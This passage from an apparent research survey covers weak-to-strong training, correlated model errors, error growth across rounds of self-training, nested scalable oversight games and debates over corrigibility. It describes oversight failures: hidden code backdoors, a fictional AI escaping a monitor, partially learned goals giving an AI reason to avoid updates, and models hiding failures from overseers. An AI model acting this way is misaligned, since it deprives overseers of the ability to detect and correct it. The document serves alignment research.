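Shin and colleagues use "overlap density" for the share of examples that contain both an easy and a hard pattern. In their experiments, weak-to-strong gains rose and fell with it. They estimate it from the overseer's confidence, without true labels. Examples on which the overseer has low confidence probably contain only the hard pattern, and high-confidence examples that resemble them probably contain both. Applying this to alignment is an inference, but it suggests that if a subtle form of misbehaviour never occurs together with an obvious one, the student cannot learn from the overseer's labels that the subtle form is wrong.

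### Overseers with a consistent bias

Statisticians divide a model's error into variance, which would change if the model trained on a different sample, and bias, which would not. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, a 2026 paper on a simple kind of regression, proves that a suitable student can always improve on an overseer whose error is mostly variance, even if the overseer's error doesn't shrink with more data. A student can sometimes improve on a biased overseer too, depending on the number of examples, the size of the models and the regularization.

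The gains can be large when conditions are right. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyses simple two-layer networks in which the student is wider than the overseer. In the best case, the student's error is proportional to the square of the overseer's, so cutting the overseer's error to a tenth cuts the student's to a hundredth. For other target functions and stopping times, the improvement is smaller or disappears.

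*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) shows that a student trained on a biased overseer's labels keeps some error however many labels it gets. This result assumes that a language model answers by choosing among several hidden "concepts", such as different styles or skills, and that alignment changes how often it uses each. In the paper's test on school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from the answers of weaker models.

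A method called label refinement helps but doesn't solve the problem. The strong model reads several examples labelled by the overseer, works out what the overseer seems to want, and writes new labels to train on. Somerstep and colleagues prove that these labels remain imperfect because the model still gives some weight to the wrong concepts. They also describe an idealised procedure that reaches the right answer from the same data, but it is probably impractical for real language models.

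Which mistakes a student copies also depends on what each model represents internally. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) treats fine-tuning as learning a simple function of features the model already has. It finds that the student falls short of its potential where its main features cover something the overseer's features miss. Suppose a grader can't check citations and ignores them when marking essays. A student that could check citations will learn from the grades that citations don't matter.

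Other mistakes do no lasting harm. If an error pattern doesn't match the student's main features, the student can memorise every wrong label in its training examples and still answer new questions correctly.

### Training for too long

Training on an overseer's labels reduces the disagreement that any improvement depends on. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove for classification that

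|student's loss − overseer's loss| ≤ C√d,

where d measures the difference between the two models' predicted probabilities and C is a constant. As d approaches zero, so does any possible improvement.

The same applies to calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. On a scale from 0 to 2, the calibration errors of student and overseer can differ by at most 2√(1 − exp(−d)), or about 0.2 when d is 0.01. Therefore, if an overseer gives 90% confidence to answers that are right only 70% of the time, a student that imitates it closely will show most of the same overconfidence. In a loop that selects pseudolabels by confidence, the next round would then train on too many wrong labels.

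*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) follows the training of a small neural network on labels from a simpler one. When data are plentiful, the student corrects wrong labels early on, but further training can undo the improvement. Burns and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall in larger models. When data are scarce, the student fits all the labels, including the mistakes, and the number of examples determines whether it still generalises well.

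A shortage of data can even help the student. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies a student that has the same capacity as its teacher and is trained by the same rule until it fits its labels completely. The student can still do better than the teacher because it has too few examples to reproduce the teacher exactly. More labels from the same teacher would eventually remove this advantage, whereas in the theories of co-training and clustered data, more unlabelled examples help.

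### How alike language models err

Several large studies have measured how often language models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' wrong answers on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models and four options per question, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On the other, with 349 models and mostly ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company were more likely to share mistakes. More accurate models were too, even when they had different developers and architectures.

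Raw agreement can exaggerate how similar two models are. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that nearly every model is prone to choosing certain wrong options. This matters less to someone choosing an overseer, because those options mislead the student whatever the reason models choose them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjust for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Their measure is

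κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected figure is for two independent models with the same accuracies. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions. If they were independent, they would agree on about 65%, mostly because both were right. If they actually agree on 75%, κ is 0.28. (The full version uses the probabilities the models give to each option, not just their final choices.) Across 130 models, κ between models from different developers rose with capability. The measure also predicted bias in judging. After adjusting for accuracy, all nine judge models gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own.

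Newer work has found the same problem in more recent models and on other tasks. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers. Each was right on 91% to 93% of a standard test set, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much independent evidence as

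n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

separate judges. For these three, the result is 1.4. Adjusting for the difficulty of the questions barely changed the correlation between the leading models on this test.

Agreement among many models can be just as uninformative. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates and found a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors, so 30 answers are worth fewer than two independent ones. Errors were not noticeably more alike within a model family than between families. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a higher correlation, 0.77,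 for forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. But the human figure comes from earlier research, and surprising events push every forecaster's error in the same direction.

Hossain and colleagues' data also contain the most encouraging result for weak-to-strong training. The errors of a leading model and a much weaker open model correlated at only 0.07. The leading models were right 89% of the time on average and the weaker ones 66%, and at those accuracies the correlation could have been as high as about 0.5. So the weaker models were wrong only slightly more often than usual on questions that the leading models got wrong. If the same is true of an overseer and its student, which is an inference, a strong student would already answer correctly most of the questions that a weak overseer gets wrong.

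Chains of oversight rely on small gaps in ability between overseer and student, but models of similar ability seem to share more blind spots. A developer may have to choose between an overseer that understands the student's work but misses the same problems and one that makes different mistakes but understands less of the work.

When a much weaker overseer uses its own answers to grade a student, the student also loses reward for knowing more than the overseer. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, it underrated those more accurate than itself, because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong.

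The student may also pick up the overseer's mistakes most easily when it is already inclined to make them. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a model is more likely to accept a wrong answer from another source if it already leans towards that answer. So if two sources have the same error rate, the one whose mistakes resemble the model's own does more damage. This finding concerns information in a prompt, but training on labels could well have a similar effect.

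### Human judges who follow the assistant

A person's mistakes may start out quite different from a model's, but help from the model can make them alike. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked people to assess GPT-4's answers to difficult questions. The participants knew the model was usually but not always right. In one of the two studies, they researched the answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

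In the other study, 192 people answered questions on which GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, and could discuss each question with the model. Those who first read the model's arguments for both possible answers were more accurate on questions the model had got wrong, but no more accurate overall. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model did better than either did alone. They suggest that some of the gain came from people who answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. That strategy stops working once the model can correctly answer every question the person can.

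When an overseer defers to a model, the overseer's labels can become much less useful without becoming less accurate. Suppose a model and a person are each right on 75% of yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes are independent. If the person judges alone, the labels correct 75% of the model's mistakes. If the person instead follows the model on a random two thirds of the questions, the labels are still 75% accurate, but they correct only 25% of the model's mistakes. A student that starts from that model will then be trained on labels that confirm most of its old errors.

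This is a particular risk for iterated amplification, because the person's helpers are copies of the current model. Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4, but that gives people more reason to trust them, and the remaining mistakes are probably harder to notice.

### What to measure before training

Comparing the overseer's mistakes with the student's before training starts gives the best-supported forecast. Goel and colleagues did this for 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. The overseers had 1 to 3 billion parameters and had already trained on each task, while the students had 7 to 9 billion. The students were right 75.1% of the time before training, and the overseers 79.2%. Training on the overseers' labels raised the students to 82.5%, compared with 86.3% for training on true labels. The students therefore closed a little under half of the gap between the overseers' accuracy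 and the accuracy reached with true labels, much as in Burns and colleagues' experiments.

The students gained more on tasks where their initial mistakes differed from the overseer's. The correlation between κ and the gain was −0.85, which accounts for about 72% of the variation. But much of this came from differences in accuracy. After adjusting for the accuracy gap, the correlation was −0.35, which accounts for about 12% of the remaining variation. Goel and colleagues haven't shown that making two models less alike would cause a larger gain, because nobody has a good way to change a model's mistakes without also changing its abilities.

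Their results also suggest why differences between the overseer and the student help. When the overseer was wrong but a student trained on true labels was right, the student trained on the overseer's labels was right 71.9% of the time, so it was using knowledge of its own. When the overseer was right but the student trained on true labels was wrong, the student trained on the overseer's labels was right 42.2% of the time, so it had also learned things from the overseer that training on true labels had not taught. A student that combined both kinds of knowledge perfectly would have reached 89.2% accuracy.

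Comparing initial mistakes misses those the student doesn't make yet but could easily learn, such as favouring long answers. To look for these, a developer could take a sample with trusted labels, mark the examples the overseer gets wrong, and train a simple classifier to predict those errors from the student's internal features. If the classifier succeeds on new examples, the overseer's mistakes follow a pattern that the student can represent and will probably copy. If it fails, the mistakes are more likely to behave like random noise. This test is an inference from work by Lang and colleagues and by Burns and colleagues, who found in early experiments that students improved more when the overseer's errors were harder to imitate.

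Both measurements need examples whose correct labels the developer already knows. For tasks that nobody can judge reliably, the main alternative is Xue and colleagues' measure, which is derived from the two models' internal representations and needs no labels. It predicted trends in student performance in tests with 150 small models and 52 language models, but the researchers needed the true labels to confirm those predictions.

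## Whether error shrinks or grows over many rounds

Comparing an overseer's mistakes with its student's helps to forecast one round of training, and most theorems about pseudolabels also cover one round. A chain of successors is harder to predict because an increase in error that hardly matters in one round may recur in each of the next ten.

To compare the results, it helps to generalise the earlier recurrence for the overseer's error rate e and the student's error rate e′:

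e′ = a × e + b.

The factor a measures how strongly the overseer's errors carry over to the student, and b is the error that a round adds even if the overseer is perfect. If a is below 1, the error rate settles at b/(1 − a), whatever its starting value. If a is exactly 1, the error rate rises by b every round, and if a is above 1, it grows exponentially. With a starting error of 5% and b at 1%, the error falls towards 2% if a is 0.5, reaches 15% after ten rounds if a is 1, and reaches 51% after five rounds if a is 1.5.

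When the expansion factor is above 3, repeatedly applying Wei and colleagues' bound for clustered data makes it settle at a floor. With a majority vote of three copies, the new error rate is a curved function of the old one, so the slope *a* changes with the error rate.

### Self-training on data that shift

Both results assume that every round draws on the same kind of examples. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) studies a classifier that has true labels only at the start and must then keep up with changing data. In each round, the current classifier labels a batch of slightly different examples, and its successor trains on those labels.

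Their theorem concerns linear classifiers whose weights have a length of at most R. Such a classifier tries to keep every example at least 1/R from its boundary, and this distance is the margin. The loss is 0 for an example that is on the correct side by at least the margin, 1 for an example on the wrong side, and in between for an example that is correct but too close. The theorem has three main assumptions:

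- In every round, some classifier of this kind has a loss of at most α*.
- Between rounds, the examples of each class move by at most a distance ρ, which is smaller than the margin.
- The share of examples in each class stays the same.

If L is the old classifier's loss on the old data and L′ is the new classifier's loss on the new data, then with high probability

L′ ≤ 2/(1 − ρR) × L + α* + (a sampling error that shrinks as 1/√n),

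where n is the number of unlabelled examples per round. So a is 2/(1 − ρR), and b is made up of the other two terms.

The factor a comes from counting wrong pseudolabels. If the old classifier gets an example wrong after the shift, that example was within ρ of the boundary, or beyond it, before the shift. Its loss was at least 1 − ρR, so such examples make up at most L/(1 − ρR) of the data. Each wrong pseudolabel can do harm twice, because it makes the best available classifier look worse than it is and the student may fit it.

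Over T rounds, the bound grows as the sum of the starting loss and the sampling error, multiplied by exp(cT), where c is a constant. If each shift is half the margin, a is 4. If b is also zero, a starting loss of 0.1% could become 0.4%, 1.6%, 6.4% and 25.6% over four rounds. Smaller shifts reduce a, but never below 2.

Exponential growth can really happen. For any starting loss α₀ up to one quarter, Kumar and colleagues construct a sequence of distributions that satisfies all the assumptions and on which the loss after 2T rounds is at least

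min(0.5, ½ × 2ᵀ × α₀).

This lower limit doubles every two rounds, so a is about 1.4. A loss of 1% grows to at least 32% after 12 rounds and at least 50% after 14, even with unlimited unlabelled data. Kumar and colleagues think it unlikely that a different algorithm could avoid exponential growth without stronger assumptions about the data.

### Why small steps still beat one jump

Taking too few steps can also cause error, and a single jump can fail completely. After only two small shifts, an initially perfect classifier may get every example wrong. A student self-trained directly on the final data then learns the same wrong answers. With an intermediate round, the first shift is too small to carry any example across the boundary, so all the pseudolabels are correct and the student can move the boundary before the second shift. If the classes stay separable and unlabelled data are unlimited,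 the loss remains zero however many rounds follow.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on artificial Gaussian data, on handwritten digits rotated by up to 60 degrees, and on photographs of American high school seniors, to be classified by gender. The labelled photographs were from 1905 to 1935, the test photographs were from 1969 to 1973, and 14,000 unlabelled photographs were from the years between. The table shows accuracy on the final data.

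| Method | Gaussian data | Rotated digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No self-training | 47.7% | 31.9% | 75.3% |
| Self-training on the final data only | 49.6% | 33.0% | 76.9% |
| Self-training on all unlabelled data at once | 92.5% | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Self-training in order, step by step | 98.8% | 87.9% | 83.8% |

The third and fourth methods had the same intermediate examples available, so the order of training made most of the difference on the digits.

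Each example must also closely resemble some examples from the previous round. In another test, Kumar and colleagues kept the same first and last sets of digits but changed the sets in between. In every round, they replaced one twentieth of the upright digits with fully rotated ones, instead of turning all the digits a little further. The mixture changed slowly, but the new digits looked nothing like the old ones. Step-by-step training reached only 33.5% accuracy, about the same as a single jump.

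Regularizing the student also mattered. When Kumar and colleagues turned regularization off, accuracy on the rotated digits fell from 83.8% to 45.8%. Without it, the student may just copy its overseer. Regularization usually matters less as data accumulate, but here training on ten times as many images hardly narrowed the gap. Training on the old classifier's probabilities instead of definite labels was about as harmful, because the student can match those probabilities perfectly without changing.

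### Conditions that slow or stop the growth

Kumar and colleagues prove that when the data don't shift, the loss after T rounds is at most T + 1 times the starting loss, so it grows at most linearly. They also describe a case where the error doesn't accumulate. In this case, each class is a spherical Gaussian cloud, the first classifier points in nearly the right direction, the centres of the clouds move by no more than a quarter of their minimum distance from the midpoint, and unlabelled data are unlimited. If each update finds the best nearby direction, it removes whatever error the last one left, so a is effectively zero. The proof doesn't show that practical training would find that direction.

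Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, replaced the exponential bound with a linear one. If ε₀ is the starting error and Δ is the average distance between successive distributions, the error after T rounds is at most

ε₀ + O(TΔ + T/√n),

plus a term that shrinks as the total amount of data grows. This corresponds to an a of 1, with each round adding an amount that depends on the shift and the sample size. The distance is roughly how far the examples must move, on average, to turn one distribution into the next, whereas Kumar and colleagues limit the movement of every example. Wang and colleagues also allow many more loss functions. They assume that inputs are bounded, that neither the classifier's score nor the loss can change too steeply, and that the class of models is not too complex.

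The improvement is smaller than it looks when the shifts are large. The proof relies on a lemma that limits how much any classifier's error can change between two distributions. If every example moves by half the margin, that limit is at least 50 percentage points for the loss that Kumar and colleagues used, so the linear bound becomes uninformative within two rounds. The lemma gives a similar limit for a classifier that never adapts, so the linear bound alone can't explain why step-by-step training works better. The case for small steps still rests on Kumar and colleagues' examples and experiments.

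For a fixed start and finish, the bound suggests a best number of rounds, because too few leave large shifts and too many accumulate sampling error. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on four datasets, error on the final data first fell and then rose as they added rounds. *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2023) builds on this by recommending that the intermediate steps be spaced equally along the shortest path between the first and last distributions. When real intermediate data are scarce, its method generates artificial examples along that path. This requires features whose relationship to the correct label stays the same throughout.

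*Gradual Domain Adaptation via Manifold-Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Saberi, Najafi and colleagues, 2024) gives conditions under which error can also settle at a floor while the data shift. The student prepares for the worst distribution that could come next within a known family, such as pairs of Gaussian clouds. The outcome depends on how quickly the worst-case error rises with the size of the shift. If it rises slowly enough to meet the paper's condition, the formula gives an a of 2/3 and a floor of 3b. If it rises somewhat faster, a exceeds 1 and the bound grows exponentially. For two Gaussian clouds, restricting the distributions to the known family prevents error from accumulating at all, whereas the bound grows exponentially without that restriction.

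| Setting | Value of a | Guarantee over many rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Two Gaussian clouds, good start, unlimited data | 0 | Stays at the best possible error |
| Clustered data with no shift, expansion factor of 6 | 0.4 | Settles at a floor |
| Shift within a known family, with worst-case training | 2/3 | Settles at a floor |
| Shift with a limited average distance | 1 | Grows linearly |
| Shift smaller than the margin | 2 or more | Grows exponentially |

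These are upper limits, so a real loop can do better than its theorem guarantees. Every theorem with a low value of *a* makes strong assumptions about how the data are arranged.

### From rotated digits to harder tasks

None of these papers studied AI oversight, so applying them to it is an inference. Gradual self-training is the closest match among the theorems to a chain of overseers that judge steadily harder tasks, because in both cases reliable labels exist only at the beginning. For example, people can mark short proofs, and a model trained on their marks can judge slightly longer ones. Its successor judges proofs that are longer still, and after enough rounds nobody can check the verdicts directly.

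The margin suggests that each overseer needs to judge its current tasks with room to spare before it moves on, because a judgment that is only just right may be wrong on the next batch. High accuracy on current tasks isn't enough to show that an overseer has this room. Two overseers could both judge every ten-page proof correctly, yet one might start failing at eleven pages and the other only at thirty.

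The experiment with mixed digits illustrates a mistake to avoid when building the sequence of tasks. A developer who adds a few research problems to a set of school exercises, and a few more each round, changes the average difficulty slowly but includes nothing between the exercises and the research. The networks that learned addition one digit at a time had a much better sequence, because every new sum closely resembled sums they could already do.

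The match is imperfect. Kumar and colleagues assume that the share of each class stays fixed, but models probably produce fewer correct answers as tasks get harder. Their theorem also assumes that each student learns the new task only from pseudolabels, whereas a pretrained student brings knowledge of its own, which could greatly reduce *a*. But a student rewarded for approval may move towards whatever its overseer misjudges, so the shift could be worse than a natural change in the data. And nobody knows how to measure the distance between two essays or plans in units of an overseer's margin, so developers can't yet calculate ρR.

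### Training through models of intermediate size

A developer can also make the steps smaller by changing the models instead of the tasks. In Burns and colleagues' weak-to-strong experiments, a small model labelled data for a somewhat larger one, which labelled data for a still larger one, which labelled data for the final, largest student.

On chess puzzles, training through intermediate models recovered more of the performance gap than a single step did, especially for the largest students. With a single step, accuracy levelled off as the gap between overseer and student widened, but with intermediate models it kept rising. In preliminary experiments on language tasks the gain was small, and in reward modelling there was none. Burns and colleagues suggest that intermediate models help only where a wider gap between overseer and student reduces the share recovered, which happened in chess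 but not in the other two settings. If so, extra steps offer little help with reward modelling, the task closest to real alignment training.

In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) ran a longer chain on chess puzzles with Qwen3 models, from 0.6 billion parameters up to 14 billion. They also tested a filter for pseudolabels. After the overseer answers, a small network predicts from the overseer's internal state whether the answer is right, and the student trains only on the highest-scoring answers. When the smallest model was the overseer, about 95% of the labels that passed the filter were correct. The table shows the students' accuracy. "One step" means the smallest model labelled the data directly, and every method used the same number of examples.

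| Training | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, unfiltered | 27.0% | 33.7% | 38.1% |
| Chain, unfiltered | 30.1% | 34.2% | 39.1% |
| One step, filtered | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.1% |
| Chain, filtered | 36.9% | 40.1% | 48.2% |
| True labels | 36.2% | 37.0% | 40.0% |

The chain added about four percentage points for the largest student with the filter, but only one without it. With the filter, the chain's advantage also grew from one student to the next. The filtered chain beat training on true labels, mainly because the filter chose more useful puzzles. In a test with the smallest overseer, replacing the filtered labels with the official solutions made the largest student slightly worse. According to a chess engine, some moves counted as mistakes were stronger than the official solution.

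This is good evidence that several rounds can help, but Uzunoğlu and colleagues still needed puzzles with known solutions to train the filters. The filters also worked less well when the task format changed.

The table can't be used to estimate a, either. In the unfiltered chain, the shortfall compared with true labels shrinks from 6.1 points to 2.8 and then 0.9, as if a were well below one half. But when every student learns directly from the smallest model, the shortfall also shrinks, from 9.2 points to 3.3 and then 1.9, so much of the improvement comes from the larger students rather than from better overseers.

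### Nested oversight as a series of games

The experiments with chess puzzles measure accuracy when nobody is trying to deceive the overseer. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* instead treats each step of oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger model that tries to defeat it. The paper calls a chain of these games "nested scalable oversight."

Every model gets two Elo scores for each game, one for playing as the overseer and one for playing against it. If the overseer's score is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability

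1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Equal scores give 50%. The researchers then relate these scores to general ability, which they take from a public ranking of chatbots. In their model, skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises linearly with general ability, and levels off when further ability no longer helps.

Splitting a large ability gap into more steps makes each game easier, but every game must go well. Five steps that each succeed 90% of the time all succeed only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). For example, suppose the final model is 800 points above the first overseer in general ability, each extra point of ability adds one point of skill at the game, and the rules give the overseer a 400-point advantage over an equally able opponent.

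| Steps | Ability gap per step | Success per step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |
| 16 | 50 | 88% | 13% |

Success per step never exceeds 91%, even for very small steps, so beyond a certain number, adding steps lowers the overall chance of success. If the rules gave the overseer no advantage, even the smallest step would have at most a 50% chance of success, and the best choice would be a single step with a 1% chance. When the overseer's advantage is very large, the best step size approaches 174 points.

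The researchers measured four games. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers and the overseer judges between them. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden opponent. In Backdoor Code, the overseer inspects a program for a deliberately hidden fault. In Wargames, a monitor tries to keep an AI from escaping a fictional company. The table gives the estimated success when the final model is 400 points above the first overseer and the developer chooses the best number of steps.

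| Game | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

A judge who picks a side at random in Debate is right half the time, so the figure for Debate is less encouraging than it looks. All four rates fall further as the final model gets stronger. More steps help most in Debate, Mafia and Wargames, where extra ability benefits the overseer more than its opponent. In Backdoor Code, it helps the attacker more, mainly because stronger models write more working backdoors rather than because they hide them better.

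Nested oversight also fits the linear recurrence, with an unwelcome result. Let F be the probability that the chain has already failed, and q the chance that the next step fails. Then

F′ = (1 − q)F + q.

Here a is 1 − q, which is below 1, but the floor b/(1 − a) is exactly 1. If q stays the same and no later step can repair an earlier failure, the chance of failure approaches 1 as the chain gets longer. A chain of classifiers can recover from a bad round when later students correct some of its mistakes. In a chain of oversight, recovery depends on whether a model that got past its overseer would help expose the failure or hide it.

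These percentages are unreliable as forecasts. The researchers played only single steps and multiplied the results, which assumes the steps are independent. If all five overseers in the earlier example failed in exactly the same cases, the chain would succeed 90% of the time, not 59%. If one failure made the next more likely, the estimate for later steps would be too high. The opponents were told to deceive, and acting out an escape in a story is very different from attempting one. Many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person. Two debaters might also cooperate against the judge, which the game rules out. The chatbot ranking partly reflects people's tastes rather than a model's ability, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. The method is more useful than the numbers because a developer could apply it to newer models and more realistic tests.

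### How to measure a

One successful round is not enough to determine a for a real scheme. Suppose an overseer with a 10% error rate produces a student with a 9% error rate. This could mean that a is 0.9 and there is no new error, so the error rate will approach zero over many rounds. It could also mean that a is 0.4 and b is 5%, so the error rate will never fall below 8.3%.

A developer could separate the two by running the same round with overseers of different quality. If an overseer with a 5% error rate produces a student with 6%, and one with 10% produces a student with 9%, then a is (9 − 6)/(10 − 5) = 0.6, b is 3% and the floor is 7.5%. In this example, about 5,500 test questions with trusted answers would be enough to estimate a with a standard error of roughly 0.1, not counting random differences between training runs.

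The weaker overseer must make realistic mistakes. Flipping labels at random would probably make *a* look too small, because students tend to average out random errors. An earlier checkpoint of the same overseer, or a version trained on less data, would be better. All the students should start from the same model, so that differences in ability don't affect the comparison as they do in the chess chains.

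The developer should then repeat the measurement at several error rates and levels of difficulty, since *a* may rise as tasks get harder. A single average could also hide the groups of examples that matter most. If every student faithfully copies an isolated cluster, like the thermal images of dogs, *a* is 1 for that cluster even if it is 0.4 everywhere else.

This has to be done on tasks whose answers the developer knows but keeps out of the training loop. For example, people could check a set of long proofs in advance, and the models could start with short proofs and work up to the long ones. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (October 2026) lists comparisons across successive models among the research still needed, including whether review and control stay effective from one successor to the next.

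## Whether goals and values drift the way accuracy does

People can write an answer key for a set of proofs more easily than for what an AI system should want or how it should weigh honesty against kindness. Often the only available standard is the overseer's own judgment, and each round replaces the overseer with its successor.

### A standard that can move

The theorems on co-training, clustered data and shifting data compare the student's answers with true labels, which don't depend on the overseer. Without true labels, a developer can only compare each model with the one before. Suppose each new model reverses a random 1% of its predecessor's yes-or-no moral judgments. After 50 rounds, the newest model agrees with the first on only about 68% of them.

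Neighbouring examples may not help either. In Wei and colleagues' theorem, correct labels override wrong ones because neighbours share a label, but it is hard to say which moral cases are neighbours. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong gives the example of an AI whose actions would kill a pigeon. Killing it matters little in a city with too many pigeons, but a great deal if it is the last male of its species. The two situations may look almost identical to the AI even though they need opposite verdicts.

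The meaning of a written standard can also change. In a research agenda developed with Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler, Quintin Pope warns that models may start using words differently after several rounds of training on data they selected themselves. The overseer could then apply a rule such as "do not mislead the user" to fewer and fewer cases, even though the rule's wording had not changed.

A model that selects training data can also strengthen its biases in the next model. In one of Pope's examples, a model with a slight bias against some group removes "factually implausible" texts from its successor's training data. It keeps too many hostile texts about the group and too few favourable ones, so the successor is more biased and filters more harshly.

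### Christiano's basin of attraction

*Corrigibility* (Christiano, 2017) gives a reason to expect goals to be more stable than this. It uses "corrigible" in a broad sense, to describe an AI system that helps people find out whether they built the right system, correct its mistakes, stay informed about its behaviour and remain in control.

An agent normally prefers successors that share its own preferences, so if those are a distorted version of its overseer's, it will pass the distortion on. A corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences. It may know those only roughly, but it knows that the overseer would want the approximation to improve. Corrigible agents with different small errors should therefore move towards the same goal, which makes that goal the centre of a basin of attraction. Christiano compares them to walkers at the bottom of a ravine, who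 can take a false step without falling, unlike walkers on a balance beam.

Suppose an assistant has a slight tendency to flatter. While preparing training data for its successor, it notices that the data include praise for weak essays. If it is corrigible, it tells the developers, because it can predict that they would want to know.

The argument depends on corrigibility being easier to learn than human values as a whole. Christiano thinks it is, because a model needs only a rough idea of people's preferences to predict that they don't want it to lie to them or ignore the off switch. A more capable model should predict this better. But the model's reason for accepting correction must be that the overseer wants it to. If it accepts correction only as a means to long-term goals it shares with the overseer, a slight difference in those goals could make the two adversaries.

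Christiano also relies on this argument for iterated amplification. A team of copies may have slightly different values from the person it assists, but as long as the team remains corrigible, it will keep trying to correct the difference. He calls the argument informal and accepts that some small changes to a mind would push it out of the basin. Learned corrigibility also can't protect against a model that becomes unreliable in new situations.

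The claim fits the linear recurrence for error. Let d be the distance between a model's goal and the intended one. Christiano's argument implies that

d′ = a × d + b, with a below 1,

provided d is small enough for the model to remain corrigible. The dispute is over whether a model that starts near the intended goal is drawn back to it, stays where it is or moves further away.

Some goals would make a successor drift further from the goals its overseer intended. *Corrigibility Transformation* points out that many partially learned goals give an AI a reason to avoid further updates. It proposes a way to turn nearly any goal into a version that accepts updates, without making the AI perform worse.

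### Why critics expect small errors to survive

The alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky worries that helpers can't object to a purpose they don't understand, and concludes that a system made of aligned parts need not be aligned. Imitation adds a further problem because real copies are inexact. An exact copy of a trustworthy person would be just as trustworthy, but Yudkowsky asks how quickly that guarantee weakens as copies get less exact. A copy that differs only in being slightly less intelligent would probably still be safe, but one that merely passes as the person in tests could differ in any way the testers can't detect.

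Yudkowsky gives the example of a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. A developer can easily check that it solves them, but not whether it also does something else, such as secretly making the computer's memory emit phone signals. Training that rewards only what the developer can check does nothing to prevent this other behavior.

Christiano agrees that perfect imitation is implausible and doesn't rely on it. In Christiano's plan, a smarter overseer with access to the student's internal workings looks for unwanted side effects, and developers search for situations where the student would behave worst. The student might still make many mistakes, but they wouldn't come from pursuing a harmful goal. Christiano considers both parts hard.

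Yudkowsky also worries that a model could seem corrigible below human level, then behave in extreme ways after it becomes more intelligent and reconsiders the principle of corrigibility. Christiano replies that corrigibility would influence how the model reasons, so the model wouldn't treat it as a separate principle to reconsider.

Armstrong objects to the idea of "preserving" alignment from one round to the next, because a system is aligned only for certain tasks and with certain powers. A spam filter, for example, is aligned as long as it can't influence who sends or receives messages. Each round of amplification gives the new model harder tasks and more options, so alignment has to hold again under the new conditions. Any imperfect test of alignment will also favour models that are good at passing it. Armstrong therefore expects the rounds to wander among possible minds, with no reason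 to think they will end up at a good one.

Jeremy Gillen makes a related argument in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025). Gillen accepts that developers can fix the flaws they see, but expects them to run out of visible flaws before they solve the main problems. An engineer who tests a new kind of cargo ship on a lake can fix every leak, but needs theory to predict how the ship will handle an ocean storm after ten years of wear. An AI system might face its equivalent of the storm after it has helped run ten large research projects, improved its own design and thought hard about its aims. Even a model that sincerely wants to help can't report a desire it will only discover then.

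Suppose a model starts with 20 flaws that its developer can see. In each round, repairs remove half of the visible flaws, while training adds an average of 1.8 visible flaws and 0.2 hidden ones. The developer would see the number of flaws fall to about 4 after five rounds and level off at 3.6, but the hidden flaws would reach 4 after 20 rounds and keep growing.

Gillen concludes that this approach is almost certain to fail. He bases that estimate on imagining flaws that would pass every test, and admits that doing so could exaggerate the risk by producing implausible ones. Even if the estimate is too high, a model's willingness to be corrected helps only with flaws that somebody can find.

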